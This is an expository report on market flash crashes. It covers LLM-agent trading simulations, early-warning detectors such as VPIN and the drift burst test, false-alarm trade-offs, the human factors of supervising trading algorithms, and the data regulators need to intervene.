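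This intermediate speed is also why LULD missed the simulated crashes after bad news. The price fell too slowly to reach the moving band, but too fast for people to organise a response.

Making the agents faster can worsen a crash. When 400 DeepSeek agents made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the 2010-sized crash deepened from 17.3% to 35.9%, because the agents sold again before value traders had absorbed their earlier sales. The automatic freeze and the loss limit worked at either speed because neither required a response from a language model.

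None of these experiments includes high-frequency market makers that can cancel their quotes, so they leave out the most likely link between slow and fast trading. A fast market maker could treat a wave of sales from slow agents as informed selling and withdraw its quotes within milliseconds. The slow agents would then see a much lower price at their next decision, several minutes later.

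## Detecting trouble before or during a crash

An automatic safeguard that acts within seconds needs a rule for recognising trouble. Anomaly detection, the automatic identification of abnormal behaviour, could supply one. A useful detector has to define normal behaviour, register departures from it and distinguish faults from sensible responses to news, all while there is still time to act. The detectors tested so far register departures fairly well but are much worse at identifying their causes, and most give either little warning or many false alarms.

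Defining normal behaviour takes work because trading varies with the time of day. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Early Detection of Latent Microstructure Regimes in Limit Order Books*, built a detector for Bitcoin trading, where spreads regularly widen when economic data come out. They had to subtract the typical value for each hour and weekday because the detector otherwise raised false alarms at predictable times.

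### One firm or a whole market

A firm that monitors its own orders has a great advantage because it can compare them with what it meant to trade. At Knight Capital in 2012, a program that compared the shares customers ordered with those the firm traded could have caught the runaway orders within seconds, even if no one knew the cause.

Such checks help only if they run during trading. In 2012 Europe's markets regulator urged firms to monitor their systems in real time but did not clearly define "real time". According to a specialist at the technology company SunGard, quoted in *Raging Against the Algo Machines* (Flanagan, 2012), some firms decided that checking the next day was close enough.

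No one can specify which trades a whole market should make, so a market-wide monitor can only compare current trading with the past, and an unprecedented fall may be the correct response to unprecedented news. The monitor also has to use raw data, because corrected data arrive too late to stop a crash. Raw data are less reliable. WatersTechnology's *Audit Trail or Snail Trail?* reports that FINRA, the industry regulator, raised this objection when the SEC proposed a real-time record of all US orders.

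Detection is also difficult because a flash crash may be defined partly by the recovery that follows it. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*, for example, defines one as a fall of more than 3% within five minutes, followed by a meaningful recovery. A detector cannot check for that recovery during the fall, so it has to look for signs that tend to precede or accompany a crash, such as one-sided trading, a steady slide in the price or a thinning order book.

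### VPIN, a measure of one-sided trading

The best-known warning signal is VPIN, the Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading. Its inventors, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, call order flow "toxic" when market makers are losing money to better-informed traders, perhaps without realising it (*Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, 2012). Because informed traders tend to be on the same side of the market, heavy one-sided trading may be a sign that market makers will soon withdraw.

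VPIN divides trading into "buckets" of equal volume instead of equal time. For the E-mini, the share-index future at the centre of the 2010 crash, each bucket holds 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of an average day's trading. In the original version, a program labels all contracts traded in a given minute as purchases if the price rose and as sales if it fell. If the price did not change, the program repeats the previous label. It then calculates the imbalance in each bucket and averages the last 50:

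imbalance = |purchases − sales| / bucket size

VPIN = (imbalance₁ + imbalance₂ + … + imbalance₅₀) / 50

A bucket with 28,000 purchases and 12,000 sales has an imbalance of 16,000/40,000, or 0.4. If 25 buckets have an imbalance of 0.4 and the other 25 have an imbalance of 0.6, VPIN is 0.5. VPIN ranges from 0, when every bucket is balanced, to 1, when each contains only purchases or only sales.

*The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) argued that VPIN captured rising toxicity in the hours and days before the 2010 crash. According to a passage quoted in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013), VPIN was in the top 10% of its past values by 11:55 a.m., in the top 5% by 1:08 p.m., and at the highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30. The steep fall began at about 2:41, so a reliable alarm at 2:30 would have given people about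 11 minutes to respond. VPIN's inventors suggested a tradable VPIN contract to help market makers manage their risk. They also gave the example of a rule that would halt trading whenever VPIN entered its top 10%.

### The dispute over VPIN

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, rebuilt VPIN from E-mini trades and could not confirm that it set a record before the crash. Their VPIN was about 0.53 at 2:30, a level it had exceeded on 26 earlier days since January 2008, or about once a month, and it set its record only after the crash. The value also depends on where the first bucket starts, but none of the 400 starting points they tried, each 100 contracts apart, produced a record before the crash.

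They also found a flaw in the calculation. The buckets hold equal volumes, but the labels still depend on clock time, so the same trades can produce almost any imbalance if they happen faster. Their example uses an unchanged sequence of trades in a bucket of 1,000 contracts.

| Trading speed | Contracts in each minute, as labelled | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 200 and 200 bought; 300, 100 and 100 sold | 0 |
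| Twice as fast | 300 bought; 500 and 200 sold | 0.4 |
| Three times | 500 bought; 500 sold | 0 |
| Four times | 800 bought; 200 sold | 0.6 |
| Five times | 900 bought; 100 sold | 0.8 |
| Six times | 1,000 sold | 1 |

When a bucket spans fewer minutes, purchases and sales have less chance to offset each other. If a coin toss labeled each minute as buying or selling, the expected imbalance would be about 0.25 with ten equal minutes in a bucket, 0.5 with two and 1 with one. From about 2:40 to 2:55 on the day of the crash, trading filled each bucket in less than a minute, so VPIN had to rise sharply whether or not trading was one-sided.

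A warning signal should also add information that simpler measures don't provide. Andersen and Bondarenko tested how well several measures predicted the size of price moves over the next 50 buckets. The original VPIN explained 8% of the variation, and a version that ignored whether trades were purchases or sales explained 27%. The VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the coming month, explained 78%.

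VPIN's inventors, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014), replied to the critique in a paper also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*. They complained that their critics "attack a methodology we do not advocate". By then they had adopted "bulk" classification, which splits each minute's volume into purchases and sales according to the size of the price change. Andersen and Bondarenko had also tested this version. It explained 39% of later price moves, but its level at 2:30 on the day of the crash was less unusual than the original's and had been higher on 49 earlier days.

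The rejoinder also cited outside support from Wu, Bethel and colleagues (2014), whose reply to the critics is *Testing VPIN on Big Data*. At the suggestion of a CFTC commissioner, they had tested VPIN on 94 futures contracts over 66 months, using 16,000 combinations of settings. With good settings, only 7% of alarms were false. According to Flanagan, the hedge fund that employed López de Prado, one of VPIN's inventors, had donated to Wu and colleagues' research centre, but they deny that he was directly involved in the work.

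The 7% false-alarm rate is less impressive than it sounds, because an alarm counted as correct if volatility afterwards was above average. Volatile periods tend to last, so almost any sign of current turbulence would pass this test. Andersen and Bondarenko showed this by using volatility itself as the alarm for the S&P 500. Only 1.2% of alarms were false when volatility was in its top 10%, and none were when it was in its top 5%. Wu and colleagues objected that the zero came from cases with no alarms. That is hard to reconcile with the definition of a percentile, since about one day in 20 must be in the top 5%, and the objection does not affect the 1.2% figure. The comparison is still imperfect, because one share index is easier to predict than 94 varied contracts.

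The two sides also disagreed about how often VPIN would raise an alarm. Andersen and Bondarenko found that the bulk version enters its top 10% on about 16% of trading days, or roughly 40 days a year. Wu and colleagues counted about 40 alarms over five and a half years with good settings, and 140 with random ones. Part of the gap is because Wu and colleagues treated a run of high readings as a single alarm. This is reasonable, since a trader or regulator would probably do the same, but the number of alarms counted this way depends heavily on the settings.

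Later research concentrated on how trades are labelled as buys or sells. *Evaluating Trade Classification Algorithms* (Chakrabarty, Pascual and Shkilko, 2012) found that labelling trades one by one was more accurate than labelling them in bulk, for shares of every size. *Discerning Information from Trade Data* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2015) answered that bulk labels are more closely linked to signs of informed trading, which VPIN is meant to capture. But *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2015) compared the labels with accurate records of who bought and sold, and concluded that VPIN predicts volatility only because rising volatility causes errors in the bulk labels.

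The critics of VPIN have the better case. It was high before the crash, but not exceptionally so, and someone watching the E-mini would have learned more from volatility. A variation that lets purchases and sales in different buckets cancel out may deserve further work, because it shows selling pressure growing from early afternoon until the end of the crash. However, Andersen and Bondarenko caution that it may explain price changes only in retrospect.

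### The drift burst test

Prices constantly move up and down by small amounts. Over a few minutes these random movements usually outweigh any steady trend, because a trend needs time to build up. Christensen, Oomen and Renò (2020), in *The drift burst hypothesis*, developed a test for the exceptions, in which the trend, or drift, briefly outruns volatility. A simplified version is

T = (sum of price changes) / √(sum of squared price changes)

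| 25 successive price changes | Total change | T |
|---|---|---|
| 15 falls and 10 rises of 0.02% each | −0.1% | −1 |
| 25 falls of 0.02% | −0.5% | −5 |
| One fall of 0.5%, then no change | −0.5% | −1 |

The last two rows have the same total fall, but only the steady slide gets an extreme score. This is useful because a single jump is often the market's response to an announcement. The full test gives more weight to recent prices and corrects for the small bounces in recorded quotes. It measures drift over roughly five minutes and volatility over roughly 25. Because it uses only past prices, a computer could run it live.

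Christensen and colleagues applied the test every five seconds to futures on the euro, crude oil, the S&P 500, gold, corn and US Treasuries. Their data cover 2012 to 2017, with two extra years for the S&P 500. The number of bursts detected depends strongly on the threshold.

| Threshold for T, up or down | Bursts in all six markets | Bursts in S&P 500 futures |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5,010 | 549 |
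| 4.5 | 2,101 | 202 |
| 5.0 | 933 | 78 |
| 5.5 | 399 | 29 |
| 6.0 | 167 | 11 |

At a threshold of 4.5, that averages about one burst a week per market. S&P 500 futures had about one every two weeks, Treasury and corn futures had fewer, and euro, oil and gold futures had more. After 71% of bursts, the price moved in the opposite direction over the next five minutes, which is why Christensen and colleagues say that most bursts resemble small flash crashes. But most of these reversals were partial. At a threshold of 4.0, the price of S&P 500 futures fell by 0.37% in the average downward burst and recovered only 0.08 percentage points in the next five minutes.

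In simulations with a five-minute window and a strict threshold, the test caught 97% of crashes of almost 1.5% but only 40% of those of about 0.5%. It raised a false alarm on 0.6% of simulated days without a burst. Detection was harder when volatility exploded at the same time. In the most turbulent simulations, the test caught 84% of the larger crashes and 8% of the smaller ones.

The test cannot distinguish a justified fall in prices from an unjustified one. On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Share, euro and oil futures fell steeply and then recovered, while gold and Treasuries briefly rose. The pattern in prices could have looked the same if the report had been true, so someone had to check the report itself to know that the fall was unjustified.

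### Machine-learning detectors

Hiremath and Hiremath's 2026 detector is designed to warn of trouble before the price moves. It assumes that a market goes from a stable state to a hidden build-up, in which waiting orders gradually disappear, and then to open stress. Every second it calculates four signals: the loss of waiting orders, the widening of the spread, the imbalance between buying and selling, and a statistical model's uncertainty about which state the market is in. It raises an alarm when the largest signal is unusually high and still rising.

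The real-world test covered one week of Bitcoin trading on Binance. It contained five stress events, in which the spread stayed at more than three times its recent level for at least 30 seconds. The detector caught four, with an average warning of 38 seconds. In almost all the alarms, the first trigger was lost orders or the model's uncertainty. This fits the crashes of 2010 and 2014, when waiting orders shrank while the spread stayed narrow. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that five events are too few to estimate a success rate.

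Their 200 simulations show more clearly what an early warning costs.

| Signal | Average time of alarm | Stress events caught |
|---|---|---|
| New detector | 18.6 steps before stress | 54% |
| Order imbalance alone | 4.2 steps after | 83% |
| Volatility alone | 6.8 steps after | 79% |

The detector caught 98% of events with a long, clear build-up but only 3% of those with a short, noisy one. It is therefore least useful for sudden crashes, which also leave people the least time to react.

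The paper's claim that every alarm in the simulations was correct is misleading, because a filter removed the alarms that were not early detections before the score was calculated. The detector raised about 8.3 alarms per run, of which 4.5 were early detections. A trader using it live would not know which alarms to remove, so only about 54% would be correct. The perfect score reported for the week of real trading deserves similar caution.

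Market makers may cancel quotes because they have new information or for mechanical reasons unrelated to the asset's value. In *When Quotes Crumble*, Xu, Bohne and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to recognise mechanical withdrawals in a simulated market, where they knew why each quote had disappeared. The network separated the two cases much better than simple rules did. Real order books do not record traders' reasons, so it is unclear how anyone could check the network's answers in a real market.

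Other programs forecast prices rather than detect anomalies. The model that Bieganowski and Ślepaczuk tested on the October 2025 crypto crash predicts price changes three seconds ahead from order imbalances, spreads and recent trades. These signals had similar effects on its forecasts for five cryptocurrencies, which suggests that one detector might work across many assets. But the forecasts were less reliable when spreads were wide, as they are in a crash. A program could act within three seconds, though a person would need longer to find out what is happening.

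### Tests made after the fact

All of these tests on real events used recorded data. VPIN's inventors published the measure after the 2010 crash, partly to explain what had happened, so that crash is not an independent test. The same applies to an analysis by Stephen Elston of the consultancy Quantia Analytics. He told WatersTechnology that real-time monitoring would have given warnings more than a minute before the worst of the crash in some shares. The article does not give the number of warnings the method would have produced on ordinary days.

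Hindsight can affect a study even when the detector uses only past prices. Christensen and colleagues dated each burst to the moment when T was most extreme and measured the reversal from there. A live alarm would sound earlier, when T first crossed the threshold, and nobody would know how much further the price would move. A fairer test would fix the settings in advance, run the detector for months and count every alarm.

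### Why most alarms are false

A detector that is almost always right about an individual minute can still produce mostly false alarms, because crashes are rare. Suppose a supervisor monitors 5,000 stocks through a 390-minute trading day, which gives 1.95 million stock-minutes to check. If the detector wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1% of them, it will produce about 1,950 false alarms a day, or one every 12 seconds. Even if there are 20 real events that day and the detector catches them all, only about 1% of its 1,970 alarms will be real.

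Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also misses some events. The numbers of events caught in the lower two rows are assumptions.

| False-alarm rate per stock-minute | False alarms a day | Real events caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,950 | 20 of 20 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 195 | 16 of 20 | 8% |
| 0.001% | about 20 | 10 of 20 | 34% |

Most alarms would still be false if a system monitored a single index instead of 5,000 stocks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per minute, one index would produce about 98 false alarms a year. If one serious crash happens in that time, about 1% of alarms would again be real. Grouping simultaneous alarms from different stocks helps, since a market-wide fall might otherwise set off thousands at once.

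An alarm can also be statistically correct when no action is needed. The futures that Christensen and colleagues studied averaged one drift burst a week each. At that rate, the 5,000 stocks would have about 1,000 genuine bursts a day. Most would be small, and a supervisor would have no reason to stop them.

### Speed, accuracy and the cost of a wrong halt

A supervisor can weed out false alarms by waiting to see whether the unusual behaviour continues, but a real crash will continue while they wait. Suppose each of the 20 real events costs investors $10,000 a minute for five minutes, and each unnecessary halt costs them $1,000. Suppose also that 5% of false alarms are still active after one minute and 0.5% after four, while all real alarms stay active.

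| Wait before halting | False alarms left | Losses prevented | Cost of wrong halts | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,950 | $1,000,000 | $1,950,000 | −$950,000 |
| 1 minute | about 98 | $800,000 | $98,000 | $702,000 |
| 4 minutes | about 10 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $190,000 |
| 5 minutes | fewer than 10 | $0 | under $10,000 | slightly negative |

With these invented figures, waiting a minute is much better than acting at once or waiting for near-certainty, but the best delay depends on how fast the crash develops. In 2016, sterling reached its low in 38 seconds, so a one-minute wait would have prevented none of that fall.

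The best delay also depends on the response an alarm triggers. If a wrong response cost $100 instead of $1,000, acting at once would bring a net benefit of $805,000, slightly more than waiting a minute. A noisy alarm can therefore justify an inexpensive, reversible response, such as a temporary cap on order size, but not a long halt. Traders also have a reason to manipulate an alarm that triggers an automatic response. Andersen and Bondarenko note that a few trades at the end of a minute can change VPIN.

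Faster hardware can shorten the calculation, but a detector that needs several minutes of prices to recognise a steady slide must still wait for them. *In-Network Market Prediction Using Machine Learning and Limit Order Books* (2026) describes a system that runs a price-forecasting model inside a network switch, with delays of microseconds. In a hybrid set-up, the switch handled about 45% of the traffic itself, and the error rate changed by an average of 3%.

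A person's response adds far more delay than the calculation. The 38-second warning in the Bitcoin test would leave time to press a button prepared in advance, but not to investigate. The Citigroup trader needed almost 15 minutes to notice and cancel a single mistyped order. If someone had to approve a halt and tried to establish the cause first, most of the crashes in the historical record would be over before the approval came.

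## What people and machines must know together to intervene

An alarm can stop a crash only if it reaches someone who understands it and has the power to act. In a fast market, the relevant information and the power to act usually belong to different organisations. For example, a trading firm knows what it meant to buy, but only the exchange can pause the market. Research on teams in aircraft, power stations and the military helps describe what people in these organisations need to know in common, although few of those teams include competitors.

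### From individual to joint awareness

Situational awareness means knowing what is going on well enough to act on it. In 1988 the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by US scientific advisers that concentrates on military operations, still uses them:

- Perception is noticing the relevant facts.
- Comprehension is understanding what they mean.
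- Projection is working out what will happen next.

On 6 May 2010, perception would have meant noticing that bids for the E-mini were running out. Comprehension would have meant realising that a large seller was ignoring the price and that many of the buyers were intermediaries who would soon want to sell. Projection would have meant foreseeing that the remaining bids could disappear within a second. Most traders did not reach even perception, because their screens showed only ten price levels on each side.

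More data helps mainly with perception. Citigroup's trader received 711 warnings in 2022 and Knight's staff received 97 emails in 2012, but neither set of messages led anyone to understand the problem.

When several people have to act together, Endsley's standard is that each must have the awareness their own job requires, even if a teammate already has it. Endsley and Jones (2001), whom the review also quotes, defined shared awareness more narrowly, as how far team members have the same understanding of the things they all need to know. For example, an exchange and a trading firm both need to know whether the exchange's data feed is running late, but the exchange does not need the firm's price forecasts.

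The National Academies cite an analysis that found 47 studies in which situational awareness predicted performance, and several others in which shared awareness predicted team performance. The examples come from fields such as military aviation, so applying the findings to markets is an inference.

Joint awareness is harder to achieve when some of the parties are machines. According to the review, an AI system working as a teammate needs an up-to-date model of the task, the people it works with and its own limits. The people need matching models of the AI system. When a market-making program stops quoting, its internal state might include the fact that its data check has failed, while the exchange's staff see only that its bids have disappeared.

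The teams in the review mostly share a goal, as soldiers in different units do, but trading firms are rivals and one can profit from another's mistake. The people who would have to talk during a crash also resemble what the review calls ad hoc teams. They work in different places, use different terms, may not know who is in charge and have seldom worked together. Chiodo and Müller (2025) warn that algorithmic systems can cause harm, including market crashes, when they operate without awareness of one another or when their owners do not know what other systems are running.

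In January 2016 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from powerful technologies, posted a research agenda titled *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. It lists autonomous trading systems, along with autonomous vehicles and weapons, as a reason for interest in software with strong safety guarantees, but its short-term discussion of human control concentrates on vehicles and weapons. The institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017) discusses situational awareness for an operator who monitors an AI system. The operator should see how the system represents the situation, how sensitive the system is to risk, and the main reasons for its recent and upcoming decisions. A flash crash involves many such systems, and no single operator is entitled to inspect all of them.

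### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate a task because they regard people as unreliable, then rely on people to take over when the automation fails. People are left with the rare, difficult cases, and they lose the practice that routine work would have given them for handling those cases.

*Flying by the seat of their pants* (Baxter and Cartlidge, 2013) applied this argument to high-frequency trading. The people who oversee the algorithms mainly set them up, monitor them and diagnose faults.

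Monitoring is hard partly because it is dull. After about 30 minutes, people have trouble keeping their visual attention on a display that barely changes. Alarms can help, but somebody has to check that they work. Programs can also complete thousands of trades before a person reacts to the first, so a human supervisor can follow only delayed summaries.

To diagnose a fault, a person needs a mental model, a working idea of how the system behaves and what state it is in. Traders who place orders themselves update this model all day, but those who only supervise have less reason to, and what they know becomes harder to recall as they use it less. When an unfamiliar fault appears, they may have to reason from first principles while the program keeps trading.

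Even specialists watching a very simple market can miss a fault. The laboratory markets where a programming error made robots accept bad prices had only a dozen traders. Baxter and Cartlidge report that nobody noticed the error during the sessions, and that the researchers found it only through extensive analysis afterwards.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems require the most training. Traders who see a serious fault once in ten years can't learn to handle it through daily work, so they will know how to respond only if the firm has paid for practice. Firms have little commercial reason to pay for it, since the training produces no visible return in an ordinary year.

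### What trading can borrow from aviation

Aviation has faced the same ironies and has a very good safety record, so Baxter and Cartlidge looked there for practices that trading could adopt. The practices and trading equivalents in the table come mostly from their paper, while the judgements about how well each practice transfers are inferences.

| Aviation practice | Equivalent in trading | How well it transfers |
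|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorders | Records of every order on accurate clocks | Well, but mainly for learning afterwards |
| Automatic collision warnings | Warnings exchanged by trading systems | Partly, because firms have reasons to hide their positions |
| Short spells at the display for air traffic controllers | Rotating the staff who monitor trading | Well, but programs still trade faster than anyone can follow |
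| Certified software | Proof of testing before a program goes live | Partly, because firms change programs so often |
| Repeated training in manual skills | Practice in stopping and restarting systems | Well |
| Accident investigators separate from the regulator | An independent body for market crashes | Well |

The difference in pace between aviation and trading is greatest for software. Engineers conceived one type of aircraft data link in 1975, but Europe did not require it for aircraft flying under visual rules until 2005. Traders typically introduce new algorithms every few weeks. If certification took even a year, many programs would be out of use before it was complete, so a regulator would have to certify a firm's method of testing instead of each program.

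Independent investigators are a good idea because a regulator that investigates a crash may have to judge its own rules. Baxter and Cartlidge describe the official report on the 2010 crash as widely condemned for being late and inaccurate, but this is a weaker reason for independence. Although the report took almost five months, later research with separate data supported its main account.

Aviation also assigns decisions to different levels. Equipment can shut itself down, or the pilots can shut it down, but an emergency landing requires the crew and air traffic control to coordinate. By analogy, Baxter and Cartlidge suggest that a machine could shut down a single faulty trading system, while closing a trading venue or a whole market should involve people from the firms, the exchanges and the regulator. Involving all these people is sensible for a closure that might last hours, but it would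 be too slow for a pause of a few seconds, such as the five-second halt in the E-mini.

Trading differs from aviation in how one participant's protective actions affect the others. An aircraft that keeps its distance from others usually makes them safer too, but a market maker that withdraws protects itself and leaves everyone else with fewer bids. Pilots also gain nothing from another aircraft's fault, whereas traders may make money from a rival's. Aviation is therefore a better guide to how a firm can handle its own faults than to how a market can persuade competitors to keep trading.

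### A firm that prepares for failure

*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) is the most detailed study of how trading firms handle such faults. The two sociologists and their colleagues conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions between 2017 and 2020, mostly at firms that specialise in algorithmic trading. Min and Borch also closely studied Tyler Capital, a London company with about 50 staff. It trades futures at high frequency on CME, using a machine-learning system that devises its own strategies. They visited the company three times, interviewed 18 of its people and read 324 pages of internal documents, including incident reports.

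They used the firm to compare two theories of accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed one of them, normal accident theory, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen when a system's parts interact in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand, and are also tightly coupled, so that one part's output feeds the next with little slack or time to intervene. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact in new ways.

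The rival theory comes from studies of high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work for years with few accidents. Their staff look for small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations and plan for recovery. In an emergency they let the person with the most relevant expertise lead, regardless of rank. But most of these organisations are public bodies without competitors, so they can put reliability ahead of profit more easily than a trading firm can.

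An accident in February 2017 tested Tyler Capital's preparations. A ship dragging its anchor cut two transatlantic cables that the network provider had deliberately laid far apart. The firm's trading system continued to work because its computers were in CME's data centre in Illinois, but staff in London received an automatic alert that they had lost their fast connection for monitoring it. The head of trading switched to a slower monitoring tool that CME provided, consulted engineers and outside partners, and decided the tool was not good enough. He then used the kill switch to withdraw from the market. The network came back about 12 hours later, and the firm checked all its orders and reviewed its response.

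Tyler Capital had lost no money and its program had done nothing wrong, but the firm used its kill switch because people could no longer see clearly what the program was doing. Other firms routinely use a kill switch when losses become excessive. In Endsley's terms, Tyler Capital treated the loss of perception as an emergency in itself. Knight, by contrast, left its router connected in 2012 while staff searched for a fault they did not understand.

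Even so, the decision took almost 30 minutes, while Knight's collapse took only 45. Min and Borch say most firms would probably react much faster to a fault that affected trading, but they see the delay as evidence that good organisation needs automatic controls as a backup.

In 2018 Tyler Capital also hired a US law firm to run a simulated crash, followed by mock questioning from regulators. In the scenario, Tyler Capital's strategies interacted badly and set off a market panic while its monitoring was faulty. Staff had to relax some controls to make this possible. The lawyers judged the company's protections "extremely strong", but it still tightened some of its monitoring procedures afterwards.

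Min and Borch acknowledge that Tyler Capital was probably more careful than most firms, so the case is not evidence of what is normal in the industry. The firm gave up its anonymity and its managers hoped to set a standard for others, so they had reason to present it well, but Min and Borch checked what staff told them against documents and their own observations. The case shows that a trading firm can work this way, but not that doing so prevents losses, since the study does not compare the firm's record with those of less careful firms.

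### When careful firms make a crash worse

Perrow's theory fits the 2010 crash fairly well. Arbitrage tightly coupled the futures and share markets, and nobody had planned the interaction between a fund's selling program, intermediaries' position limits and the stub quotes that let shares trade at a cent. Min and Borch also cite the frequency of very short crashes as evidence that such accidents are normal. This evidence is weaker, because a single large order in a thin order book could have caused many of those crashes without any complex interaction.

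High-frequency firms trade on direct feeds from the exchanges and check them against the slower public feed, which combines prices from all exchanges. A mismatch may mean that the direct feed is wrong and that the firm's programs are about to trade on false prices. On 6 May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange's direct feeds ran about 0.008 seconds late on average, but its data for the public feed ran more than 20 seconds late for several shares. Many firms' systems detected the difference and automatically stopped trading.

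Each firm's check worked as its designers intended, but the resulting pauses removed bids from a falling market. The official report concluded that these pauses did not play a dominant part in the crash. Other researchers, whom Min and Borch follow, give the data delays more weight. The dispute remains open because firms were also hitting loss and position limits, so nobody can say how many would have kept trading if the feeds had matched. Either way, if many firms adopt the same careful rule, one late feed can make them all withdraw at once.

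Min and Borch therefore want market-wide rules alongside firms' own precautions. They suggest, among other things, a stronger duty on market makers to keep quoting in turbulent periods. When they wrote, the standard agreement for derivatives market makers at the London Stock Exchange required them to be present for only half of a normal trading day. A stronger duty would conflict with the freedom to use a kill switch, which Tyler Capital needed when it lost its cables. An exchange could partly resolve this conflict by allowing a firm to withdraw if it reports a fault, but the exchange would then need a way to check the report.

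### Who sees what during a crash

*The Role of Visual Analysis in the Regulation of Electronic Order Book Markets* (Paddrik, Haynes and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three sets of market data. Private messages pass between one trading firm and the exchange. Public feeds send everyone the same prices, trades and visible orders. Regulatory data combine the private messages of all firms and label each one with its sender. The table extends this classification to the other organisations involved in a crash, based partly on the investigated cases and partly on how markets are normally organised.

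| Organisation | What it sees best | What it usually cannot see | How soon | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Its own orders, positions and intentions | Who else is trading, and why | Programs in microseconds or milliseconds; staff in minutes | Cancel its orders; keep trading or withdraw |
| Broker | Its clients' orders and credit | Clients' trades through other brokers | Automatic checks in milliseconds; staff in minutes | Block a client's orders |
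| Exchange | Every order on its own market, including hidden ones | Orders elsewhere, and traders' reasons | Programs in microseconds; staff in minutes | Pause its own market; cancel some trades |
| Clearing house | Members' completed trades and positions | Orders that have not traded | Often at set times of day | Demand more margin |
| Regulator | Combined records from many firms | Traders' reasons | Public prices at once; full records a day or more later | Question firms; use emergency powers |

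The organisations with the widest view of the market are the last to get it. Intention is the scarcest information, because only the firm that sent an order knows its purpose. An exchange that receives a huge sell order cannot tell whether it is a pension fund's deliberate sale or a typing error, although the two call for quite different responses.

Outsiders with only public data can also misdiagnose an event long after it happens. Nanex inferred from the pattern of trades that Knight had released its own test software by mistake, and in 2013 Baxter and Cartlidge still considered this the most convincing explanation. The SEC, which had access to Knight's records, traced the orders to old code on one server.

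### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The main US attempt to give regulators a complete view of the market is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of orders and trades in US shares and share options that also identifies the customers behind them. The SEC at first wanted most of the data in real time, but the rule it adopted in July 2012 gave firms until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report it. Brokers began reporting in June 2020, ten years after the 2010 crash.

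In the meantime, the SEC used technology from Tradeworx, a high-frequency trading firm, to collect the exchanges' direct feeds. According to Baxter and Cartlidge, the feeds included orders that never led to trades, which the official record of trades left out. They did not cover trades in dark pools or show who had placed each order.

The disputes over the audit trail in 2025 were about money and privacy. In February the SEC exempted firms from reporting the names, addresses and birth years of most individual customers. In July a federal appeals court struck down the formula for dividing the system's costs, but neither decision made the data available any sooner.

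The audit trail can shorten an investigation by months, but it cannot help anyone stop a crash because it arrives the next morning. It also leaves out futures. In a repeat of the 2010 flash crash, it would show the collapse in individual shares in detail but not the E-mini sales that came first, so investigators would still have to combine it with the futures regulator's records.

### Displays and AI for supervisors

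Supervisors who got faster data would still have to make sense of it. Paddrik and colleagues put message traffic at 80 to 100 million a day, an average of about 1,000 a second around the clock. They wrote that regulators often lacked both the storage and the software to analyse all the activity in a market.

They proposed better displays, such as a heat map that colours each price level according to the number of waiting orders, so that a gap in the bids shows up as a pale area. In 2010 such a map of the whole E-mini book would have shown the shortage of bids that traders could not see on their screens. Other displays could compare one account's orders with those of the rest of the market, to help an investigator see whether the account's behaviour was unusual. These displays support perception and some comprehension, but they cannot show why an account is selling.

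AI could do some of the sorting. The National Academies call for research on AI that combines information, ranks it and sends it to the people who need it. At Citigroup, such a system might have grouped the monitoring desk's 284 alerts into one message saying that a single trader was selling 284 stocks at once. According to the Future of Life Institute, a study by the computer scientist Michael Wellman is meant to inform both monitoring technology and rules for markets with many algorithmic traders.

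A supervisor who relies on AI summaries faces Bainbridge's ironies of automation again. The system will handle ordinary days well, so when a summary is wrong, the supervisor will have had less practice at reading the raw data. Summaries should show how old their data are and how confident the system is, and supervisors should regularly work through past events without summaries. A wrong summary would do more damage at a regulator than at one firm, since the regulator might act on the whole market.

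### What an effective system would need

These failures suggest that the most basic thing to have in place before a crash is a common clock. Suppose an exchange with an accurate clock records a price fall at 2:45:13, and a broker records a sale 30 milliseconds later. US rules let a broker's clock be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, so the sale may have happened anywhere from 20 milliseconds before the fall to 80 milliseconds after it, and nobody can tell from the records which event could have caused the other. The permitted error is several times the 7 to 8 milliseconds that orders in New Jersey took to follow price changes in Chicago in 2010. Baxter and Cartlidge note that synchronised timestamps were among the best-supported proposals in the British government's Foresight study of computer trading.

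The data also have to cover every market to which a shock can spread. Exchange staff who see only their own order book cannot tell whether buyers have moved to a rival exchange or left the market. For US shares, useful live data would cover at least the main share exchanges, index futures and the largest funds that track the indices. A count of the bids within 1% of the current price in each market, updated every second, would provide most of what was missing from traders' screens in 2010, without listing every order.

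Trading systems should also report their own condition in a form that other machines can read. An exchange can see that a market maker has cancelled its quotes, but not whether the cause is a failed data check, a position limit or a fault. A short status code could give the reason. Germany made a start in 2013 with a law that required firms to tag orders with the algorithm that produced them. As Min and Borch explain, the tags let regulators question a firm afterwards about particular trading decisions. A status code would have to arrive during the event, and firms would have to face a penalty for sending false ones.

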